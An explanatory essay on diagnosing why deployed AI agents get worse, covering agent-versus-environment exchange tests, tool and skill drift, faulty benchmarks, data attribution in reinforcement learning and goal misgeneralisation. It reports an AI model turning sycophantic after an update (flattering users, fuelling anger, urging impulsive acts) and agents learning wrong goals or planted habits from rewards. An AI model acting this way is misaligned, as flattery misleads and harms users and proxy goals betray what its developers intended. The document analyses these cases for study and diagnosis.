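A deployed agent can get worse because its developers changed it, because its environment changed, or because the two changes work badly together. Suppose an agent that books flights on an airline's website succeeded in 90 percent of tasks in March but only 60 percent in May. In April, its developers gave it a new model and the airline redesigned its checkout page. The monthly success rates can't show which change caused the drop, because the May bookings differed from the March bookings in both model and page.

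Examining individual failures doesn't settle the question either. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, random sampling, a condition in the environment, or a combination of these.

### Layers that can change separately

At least seven layers can change independently. The table gives an example of each change for the booking agent and lists what an engineer would need to have saved to retest the old version.

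| Layer | Example of a change | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | The old weights, or access to the old version |
| Prompt and memory | The agent's notes describe a page that no longer exists | Dated copies of both |
| Tools | A parameter called "date" becomes "departure_date" | The old tool definitions and code |
| Websites and data | The airline redesigns its checkout page | A working copy of the site |
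| Serving software | An update alters how the servers choose tokens | The old software and its settings |
| Users | More customers ask for multi-city trips | A sample of the old requests |
| Scoring test | Only refundable fares now count as successes | The old scoring program |

A change in what users ask for is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95 percent of simple trips and 55 percent of multi-city trips. If one request in eight is for a multi-city trip, its overall success rate is 90 percent. If half the requests are for multi-city trips, the rate falls to 75 percent, although the agent handles each kind of trip as well as before. Comparing success rates within each kind of request would show that the drop came from the mix of requests.

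Seven layers with two versions each make $2^7 = 128$ combinations, which is too many to test. An engineer can instead group the model, prompt, memory and serving software as "the agent" and the tools, websites, data and users as "the environment", and score every run with the same test.

### The exchange test

An exchange test runs both versions of the agent in both versions of the environment. Suppose the success rates are as follows.

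| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| New agent | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The success rate drops by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60. If the engineer changes the environment first, the success rate falls to 0.78, so the environment accounts for 0.12 of the drop and the agent for 0.18. If the engineer changes the agent first, the agent accounts for 0.02 and the environment for 0.28. The Shapley value averages the two orders, attributing 0.20 of the drop to the environment and 0.10 to the agent.

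The order matters because the changes interact. Separately, they lower performance by 0.12 and 0.02, which add up to 0.14, but together they lower it by 0.30. The remaining 0.16 appears only when the new agent uses the new site. Perhaps the new agent submits forms without rereading them. This did little harm on the old page, which listed any mistakes and let the agent correct them, but the new page charges the card immediately.

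Engineers often have only three of these four numbers. In the old logs, the old agent scored 0.90 on the old site, and in tests on the new site, the old agent scores 0.78 and the new agent 0.60. The airline has taken the old site down, so the engineers can't test the new agent there and can't tell whether it is worse in general or only on the new page. If it would have scored 0.72 on the old site, it is worse than the old agent by 0.18 on both sites, and its developers should look for a general fault. If it would have scored 0.88, they should look for something about the new page that it handles badly.

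Measuring the new agent on the old site requires a copy of the site saved before the redesign. The copy must respond as the site did, with the same fares, seats and error messages. Saved pages alone are not enough, because the new agent may click something that the old one never did.

The test also takes many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the typical error is 0.04 for the environment's average contribution of 0.20 and 0.08 for the interaction of 0.16. Detecting an interaction of that size with 80 percent probability takes about 190 runs per cell, or 760 in all. At ten live bookings a day, that would take eleven weeks, and the site changes every two weeks. With saved copies of both agents and both sites, the engineer could do all the runs at any time.

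### Training that helps with only one set of tools

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) in effect ran an exchange test in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and then changed the tools. The old version had 13 tools with names such as "Go" and "Open". The new version merged them into five, so the agent had to call "ReceptacleControl" with the action "navigate_to" instead of "Go". The prompt described whichever version was in use, and the tasks stayed the same.

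They also varied the harness, the code around a model that determines what it sees and what happens to its output. The basic harness described each tool in one line. The detailed harness explained when each tool works, and after every step it listed the available tools and the object the agent was carrying. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and harness | Untrained, old tools | Untrained, new tools | Trained, old tools | Trained, new tools |
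|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, basic | 1.3 | 5.4 | 56.0 | 5.2 |
| 3B, detailed | 13.9 | 14.6 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| 7B, basic | 7.4 | 13.5 | 55.6 | 2.7 |

With the basic harness, training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate by 54.7 points on the old tools and lowered it by 0.2 points on the new ones. The trained model scored 50.8 points lower with the new tools than with the old ones, while the untrained model scored slightly higher. The effect of the new tools therefore depends on which agent uses them.

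The larger model's errors suggest that invalid tool calls were the problem. After training with GiGPO and the basic harness, it often called tools that existed in neither version, such as "GoTo", and 81.2 percent of its calls under the new version were invalid. With the detailed harness, 95.7 percent of its calls were valid in form, though the environment rejected about a third of those because the action was impossible then. The detailed harness benefits from the simulator's list of available tools, which a live website wouldn't provide.

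*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents in a grid game where both the environment and the agent changed. The environment shifted every 25 steps, and the agent's own abilities changed every 100 steps, for example by making its moves fail more often. With every disturbance active, five models won between 0 and 50 percent of games. These scores can't separate the effects of the two kinds of change. They may also reveal little about the effect of changes in the agent, because the four stronger models' successful games averaged only 23 to 85 steps, so many ended before the agent's abilities first changed. The paper also varied one factor at a time, but with only five games per setting.

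### Renamed parameters and extra tools

Many interface changes are smaller than a merger of 13 tools into five. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the text describing tools but not what the tools do. They used Qwen3.5-9B without further training. The table gives its accuracy on 300 questions from DICE-BENCH, which tests whether a model can find the details for a tool call in a conversation among several people.

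| Change to the interface | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples and promotional wording in descriptions | 0.760 | 0.747 |
| Renamed and reordered parameters | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 0.757 | 0.710 |
| All of these | 0.763 | 0.713 |

The accuracy before the change should be the same in every row, but it varies by 0.010, or three questions. The model answered four fewer questions correctly when the descriptions were altered and two fewer when the parameters were, so those effects are hard to distinguish from noise. It answered 14 fewer correctly when a tool was added. But each question in this test originally came with only one tool, so the extra tool gave the model a choice it didn't have before. A booking agent that already has 20 tools might lose less accuracy from one more.

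Renaming lowered performance much more in the household simulation. When Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and parameters without merging any, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the basic harness fell from 56.0 to 19.7 percent. Training on one set of names may make a model depend on them. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the tool names unchanged.

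A simple program can repair many of the resulting errors. It checks each call against the tool's current definition for a missing tool name, missing fields or badly structured arguments. If it finds any, it sends the model a list of the errors and prompts it for a corrected call. If the call names no tool, the program first prompts the model to choose one. With all the interface changes in place, this raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-BENCH, and from 0.580 to 0.805 on 200 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the changes were more severe. Simply prompting the model again raised accuracy only to 0.727 and 0.610, respectively.

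The repairs did more than undo the damage from the interface changes. On DICE-BENCH, they produced 29 more correct answers, but 10 of these were to questions the model had already got wrong with the original interface. On the other test, this was true of 12 out of 45. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence about what caused the decline.

The program also can't catch a call that is well formed but wrong, such as a booking for the wrong date. Of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH after the interface changed, 22 passed the check. The method recovered only one of the 11 drift-induced failures of Llama-4-Scout, which often failed to name a tool. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the interface changes themselves, but they also examined 11 entries in the changelogs of Notion and Stripe, two software companies, and found that nine described similar changes.

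### A good detector ignores harmless changes

Engineers can also monitor the environment directly, without waiting for the agent to fail. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this for skills, which are written procedures that an agent reuses, such as instructions for deploying a web service. A skill can go out of date when a package, web address or login method changes.

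Most changes in the environment don't affect a particular skill. A skill that installs version 2.1 of a package may fail when that version disappears, but not if it mentions the version only in a comment about its history. Fan and colleagues built the DriftBench benchmark, which has 281 changes that break a skill's assumptions and 599 controls that don't. Of the controls, 250 change an actual value, such as a version number in a comment, without affecting the procedure.

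Testing a detector requires harmless changes as well as harmful ones, because a detector that raised an alarm at every change would find all the harmful ones. In the study, automatic checks that tested every address, version and setting detected 30 percent of harmful changes and raised false alarms on 40 percent of harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 changes affect a company's skill files in a month and 20 of them are harmful. At those rates, the checks would produce 6 useful alarms and 392 false ones, and the engineers would probably soon stop reading the alarms.

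The researchers' method, SkillGuard, has a language model decide which values the procedure depends on, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, but by a standard calculation its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or about 6 false alarms in the same month. It detected 76 percent of harmful changes, or about 15 of the 20, with the best of five language models, but only 24 percent with the worst. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had also proposed the benchmark's artificial changes, which may have given it an advantage.

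Of 49 real skills, 22 were initially counted as out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of those and missed the other ten. It also flagged two more skills, which a later review concluded were out of date as well. This kind of alarm shows that something a skill relies on has changed, but an engineer still has to check whether that change explains the agent's decline.

Knowing exactly what changed also helps with repair. A language model told only that a skill was out of date fixed it 10 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when it was also told which assumption had been violated and where. Most of these repairs counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text. The researchers didn't run the repaired skills to see whether they worked. None of the three attempted repairs to changed login methods succeeded.

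### When the scoring test is wrong

An agent can also appear to fail because the test is faulty. ELT-Bench asks agents to collect data from various sources, load it into a database and turn it into specified tables. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) first changed only an agent's model, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of correct tables rose from 1 percent to 22.66 percent (46 of 203). They then kept the agent the same and corrected the test, and the share rose to 32.51 percent (66 of 203).

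A language model looked for the faults by examining all 660 columns that didn't match the expected answers in 81 failed tasks. For each column, it tried to find a database query that would reproduce the expected values, and a data engineer reviewed every report. One task asked for the growth rate of each country's economy. The agent wrote Aruba's as 0.0441 and the answer key had 4.41, so the test marked the whole column wrong. In another task, the answer key labelled users with a reputation score of exactly 995 as the most influential, although 305 users ranked above them.

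Zanoli and colleagues report that 82.7 percent of the 81 failed tasks contained at least one fault in the benchmark. Most of those tasks also contained an error by the agent, so this figure alone exaggerates the benchmark's role in the failures. Only 12 tasks had benchmark faults alone, and the agent was responsible for two thirds of the mismatched columns.

The two main corrections interacted, as changes to an agent and its environment can. Making the scoring program more flexible added 15 correct tables, and removing columns with unreliable answers added 4, but doing both added 20, one more than the sum. At least one table therefore needed both corrections to pass.

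A faulty test can make an agent appear to get worse even if the test never changes. If an update leads an agent to write growth rates as decimals instead of percentages, its score may fall even though its calculations are as good as before. Such a test can also make an agent appear to improve. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed the tools used by Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, its score rose from 0.740 to 0.777, but they found that 15 of the 23 apparent gains came from differences in formatting. Engineers can often check for this without new runs by saving the agent's outputs and scoring them again with a corrected test.

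### Answers that no agent wrote

A harness can fail in ways that look like mistakes by the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied where errors entered 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the runs came from the Who&When benchmark. Claude read each log and marked the earliest error that led to the failure.

The errors usually began in the agents' own reasoning. In 71 runs, the error first appeared in the team's plans, notes or beliefs about the task, compared with 10 runs where it first appeared in the connection to a tool and two where it first appeared in the external environment. In the Who&When runs, the error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. These figures depend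 on Claude's judgement, which no human annotators have checked. On the Who&When runs, Claude placed the error within one step of the existing human label 59 percent of the time.

One of the study's findings doesn't depend on Claude. While annotating, the researchers noticed that many of the longer runs ended the same way, so they searched the text of all 184 logs in Who&When. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the agent directing the team, and the run had crashed. In 25 of those 26, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

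In 21 of those 25 runs, the agent that the benchmark labels as at fault is not the one whose request was blocked. Most often it is the one browsing the web. Some of these labels may mark real mistakes made earlier, since the crash came at the end of the run, but the logs can't show whether the team would have corrected them if the run had continued. Models' low scores on the long runs therefore include cases where the harness cut the work short.

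### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in its infrastructure. It denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

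InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, lists the faults and the models they affected.

| Fault | Models | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worst on August 31, with 16 percent of requests affected in one hour |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
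| A compiler, which translates code for the hardware, introduced an error into the selection of likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Users saw different symptoms depending on the fault. According to unofficial study notes that share the postmortem's title, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The misrouted requests had gone to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer inputs.

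Users of the same model could also have very different experiences. An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reports that the routing fault began on August 5 with 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests and grew after August 29, when the company changed how it distributed traffic. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. A developer using Google's service could have tested Sonnet 4 thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

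The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later requests tended to go there too. Suppose 16 percent of requests go to the wrong servers and each user sends 20. If the system chose a server independently for each request, about 97 percent of users would get at least one bad answer. If it always sent a user back to the same server, 16 percent of users would get only bad answers and the other 84 percent would get none, though the overall rate of bad answers would be the same.

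An overall average can hide such a fault for a long time. Suppose requests succeed 90 percent of the time on the correct servers and 60 percent of the time when misrouted. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls from 90 to 89.76 percent. By the earlier delay rule, detecting that drop would take about 290,000 scored tasks. If 16 percent were misrouted, it would take about 800 tasks. As with monitoring a single tool, comparing the two groups of servers directly would be much faster, but the engineer would have to suspect the servers already.

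The models, dates and servers affected help separate the causes. The routing fault affected only Sonnet 4, so it can't explain bad answers from Haiku 3.5 or Opus 4.1. The wrong setting began on August 25, so it can't explain complaints from early August. Between August 25 and September 2, two faults affected Sonnet 4, and the date and model name aren't enough to distinguish them. A record of which server handled each request could be, because the faults involved different server configurations.

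The list of affected models kept growing until late in the investigation. On September 12, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults. Ten minutes later, Anthropic announced that it had identified the root causes and taken measures against each. It closed the incident on September 17.

Anthropic faced similar complaints in spring 2026, and this time comparing products quickly narrowed the search. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents. The company says it could immediately confirm that neither the software that runs the models nor its API, through which developers send requests to the models directly, was affected. That suggested the cause was in the layers around the model,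 such as the products' prompts and settings, rather than in the model itself. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

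## Which training experience taught the agent a behaviour?

When an agent misbehaves because of its training, its developers may want to know which experience was responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Unlike credit assignment, which covers only the actions in one attempt, it covers everything the model trained on.

An example's effect is the difference between the model trained with it and the model that training would have produced without it:

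$$\text{effect}(z) = f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-z}).$$

Here $z$ is the example, $\theta$ and $\theta_{-z}$ are the final parameters with and without it, and $f$ measures the behaviour, such as how likely the booking agent is to choose a tight connection.

### Removing one attempt changes the later ones

With a fixed dataset, an engineer can measure this effect by deleting the example and retraining on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the data collected afterwards depends on the example, because each update changes what the agent does next. Suppose the booking agent chooses a tight connection at update 100 and the trip happens to succeed. Without that attempt, the agent would have made different attempts from update 101 onwards.

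If an engineer removes a training example and retrains the agent on recordings of the original later attempts, the new agent learns from data it would not have produced. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the example's effect by removing it and letting the agent collect new data afterwards. This is the right effect to measure, but the two training runs then also differ by chance.

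*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports three training runs of a small language model that differed only in their random seeds. The resulting models showed a deliberately planted habit on 100, 40 and 70 percent of test prompts. If runs vary this much by chance, detecting a 10-point effect of one training example with 80 percent probability would take about 140 runs with the example and 140 without it. This figure is rough because it relies on three runs, and pairing runs with the same seed might reduce it. Even then, each run contained about 16,000 attempts, too many to test one by one.

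### Estimating the effect from gradients

Gradient methods estimate an example's effect from a single training run. A common one, TracIn, uses the fact that a small change in the parameters changes $f$ by approximately the dot product of that change and the gradient of $f$. When update $j$ uses example $z$, the example moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta_j$ times its own gradient $g_j(z)$. The estimate adds up the results over all updates that used the example:

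$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_j(z).$$

Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and an example that the trainer used twice.

| Update | Behaviour's gradient | Example's gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.2 |

The score is 0.3. If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability of choosing a tight connection, the example multiplied that probability by about $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, raising it, for instance, from 0.20 to 0.27.

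The score leaves out everything that happens after the trainer last uses the example, which Liu and colleagues divide into two effects. Later updates start from different parameters, so they would differ even with the same data (the optimisation effect). The changed policy also collects different data (the sampling effect).

These later effects can matter more than the original update. If each later update undoes 10 percent of the example's remaining effect on the policy, $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent of the effect is left after ten updates. But if the changed policy also collects data that add back 15 percent each time, the effect grows by a net 5 percent per update, to $1.05^{10} \approx 163$ percent of its original size. The score is 0.3 in both cases.

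### Attribution within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by limiting attribution to one round of PPO. At the start of a round, the current policy fills a buffer with new records. Each record contains a situation, the agent's action and an estimate of the action's advantage. The trainer then makes several updates using only this buffer, so the data are fixed within a round.

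The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In a simple grid game, Hu and colleagues compared each estimate with the average result of many runs that started with the same action in the same situation. Many of the harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign, so training encouraged bad moves or discouraged good ones.

The records that strengthen a behaviour can also change during training. In a driving simulation, an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from similar traffic situations. By the end, most influence scores were close to zero and were mostly noise.

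Hu and colleagues then deleted harmful records before each round's updates. Across the test environments, the agents needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while deleting records at random made training worse. With the method, training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text took about a quarter of the time. The gains in the test environments may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several amounts of deletion and reported the best result.

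These results show that the scores help to identify records that hinder learning, but they don't show which experience caused a behaviour that appears many rounds later. Hu and colleagues concede that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the data and the model depend on each other.

### Following an example through later rounds

RL-IF extends the estimate over several rounds by calculating how each later update shrinks, enlarges or redirects the original change. In a simulated spacecraft landing, some records that helped steady the craft looked harmful when Liu and colleagues considered only one round, but beneficial when they considered several. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an attempt.

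To test the estimates, the researchers removed groups of records, retrained two simulated robots for two rounds with newly collected data, and measured the effect. They calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, where 1 means both rank the groups in the same order and 0 means the rankings have no relationship.

| Estimate | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
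| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking the later updates clearly helps, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. Some of the error may come from randomness in the retraining, but an engineer still could not rely on such a score to identify a single responsible experience.

The sampling effect made almost no difference, but it had only two rounds to build up. Liu and colleagues also prove that it grows slowly under certain conditions. One is that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the example, so the proof does not cover training at a constant rate. They acknowledge that the effect may not always be small.

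The estimate is still useful for choosing data. Liu and colleagues used it to delete harmful records, and training on six tasks then needed 42.8 percent fewer attempts on average to match ordinary PPO. It also needed fewer attempts than the single-round method on every task. *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, another 2026 paper, applies data attribution to language models trained with PPO to filter out faulty reasoning that outcome rewards miss.

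### Searching for a planted cause

To check whether attribution finds the right attempts, researchers need a case where they already know the cause. Nautiyal created one by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from ten examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 updates, a randomly chosen half of the attempts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT", so the attempts that received the bonus were the known cause.

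If there are $n$ bonus attempts, a method can be scored by the share of its top $n$ choices that are correct. Random guessing scored about 9 percent. The best gradient methods scored 39 to 42 percent, but so did simply choosing the updates with the largest gradients, without considering the habit.

This happened because, under GRPO, a model learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ. The bonus created such differences and so produced larger gradients. The methods had found the updates that changed the model, but not the attempts from which it learned the habit. Among the early updates that changed the model, every method performed within about 3 percentage points of chance.

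Those tests used one gradient for all the attempts in an update. Nautiyal therefore also generated new responses from partly trained models and calculated a gradient for each response. The next table gives the probability that a method ranks a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The figures are corrected for each response's probability under the model.

| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
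|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Neither measure worked in all three runs. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance. An engineer with only one run and one set of responses could therefore have reached either conclusion. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more consistent signal, but it may not help with a behaviour that no single word identifies.

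Retraining showed much more clearly which attempts had taught the habit. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus lasted throughout training, Nautiyal removed the bonus attempts and trained again. The habit became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in the three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference. These results come from one small model and one artificial habit, and Nautiyal already knew which attempts to remove. An engineer investigating an unplanned behaviour first has to find a plausible group of attempts to test.

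### Goals that training can't tell apart

Sometimes no experience can explain why an agent learned one behaviour instead of another, because every experience rewarded both. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

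Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ the reward for reaching the end. In training, $R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$ for every trajectory $\tau$, so replacing one reward with the other would leave every advantage, every update and the final agent unchanged. Attribution could identify attempts that strengthened running to the right, but no attempt gave the agent a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The choice between them came from what the network and the training algorithm learn most easily.

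Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

When the coin was moved, the agent could have learned either to move right or to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between these explanations. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The policy and critic networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal from the same training experience.

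A success rate can hide the fact that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The first agent could therefore have collected the coin in most of those levels without looking for it.

Training can distinguish the goals if it includes situations where they lead to different rewards. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

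A few levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are not always enough to teach the agent the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games. In two of them, the agent pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough. If only 1 percent of levels distinguish the goals and the reward is at most 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it. Choosing levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score usually helped, but in one game a method that had to estimate this shortfall did worse than ordinary training.

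A booking agent could learn the wrong goal in the same way. If an airline's site always lists the cheapest fare first during training, "choose the cheapest fare" and "choose the first fare" earn the same reward. When the site starts sorting by travel time, an agent that learned the second rule begins to fail, which reveals an ambiguity that was there all along.

The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then tested which object each agent preferred in 276 pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

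Earlier learning could also block later learning. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then black crosses can rely on the shape it already knows, so it learns less about black. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order in which the agent learned them could considerably change its final preferences. The effect of the second stage therefore can't be measured without accounting for what came before it.

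### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A single update to a commercial model combines many changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, the problem was clear by April 27, and the company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

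The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

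A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, flattery wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad w > \tfrac13.$$

Two changes each add 0.2 to the weight of user feedback. Either is safe alone, but together they raise the weight to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery.

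OpenAI's tests did not detect the model's sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. If the model had learned to seek users' approval, a test based on that approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

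The update very likely caused the behaviour, because the behaviour appeared with the new version and OpenAI could compare that version with the old one. There is much weaker evidence about which change in the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. It reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight versions of the model.

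The company's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, the longer account described several changes acting together.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI had better evidence when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that the mentions were concentrated in responses to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

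The researchers then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, because the outputs being compared came from the same task. The outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, but rewarding them would have made the words more common whether or not the words themselves earned the reward.

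The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. The parallel rise supports this but doesn't prove it, since another part of training could have increased mentions in both settings, and OpenAI reports no run without the Nerdy reward.

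Both of OpenAI's investigations traced a behaviour to reward signals. These are easier to test than individual attempts because there are far fewer of them, and an engineer can remove one and train again. But once a behaviour has entered later training data, removing the original reward may not be enough. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company identified the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

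## How can a behaviour be corrected while conditions keep changing?

An engineer who knows why an agent fails can retrain it, edit its memory or let it keep learning from its own results. Any of these can correct the behaviour, but retraining can damage skills the agent already had, and the next change in the environment can make the new behaviour wrong too. The choice of method also affects how hard the next failure will be to explain.

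### Why a correction can damage other skills

Suppose an airline redesigns its checkout page and developers retrain a booking agent until it succeeds on the new page. The agent then makes more mistakes when booking hotels, which the new training didn't cover. Both skills depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves one can damage the other. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

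The amount of forgetting depends partly on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two across tasks, model families and sizes, and found that SFT caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning could reach high performance on the new task with little forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found a similar difference after training dozens of models with different settings for each method, so a poor choice of settings is less likely to explain it.

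In that study, the KL divergence between the model before and after training predicted how much it forgot. Suppose the booking agent pays with a saved card 60 percent of the time, a typed card number 30 percent and a bank transfer 10 percent. The airline then stops accepting saved cards. If the developers fine-tune the agent on demonstrations that all use bank transfer, it learns to use only that, and the divergence from the old policy is $\ln(1/0.10) \approx 2.30$. Under reinforcement learning, the agent's own successes contain three typed card numbers for every transfer. A policy that keeps those proportions has a divergence of only

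$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} \approx 0.92.$$

Both policies solve the problem, but the second stays closer to what the agent did before.

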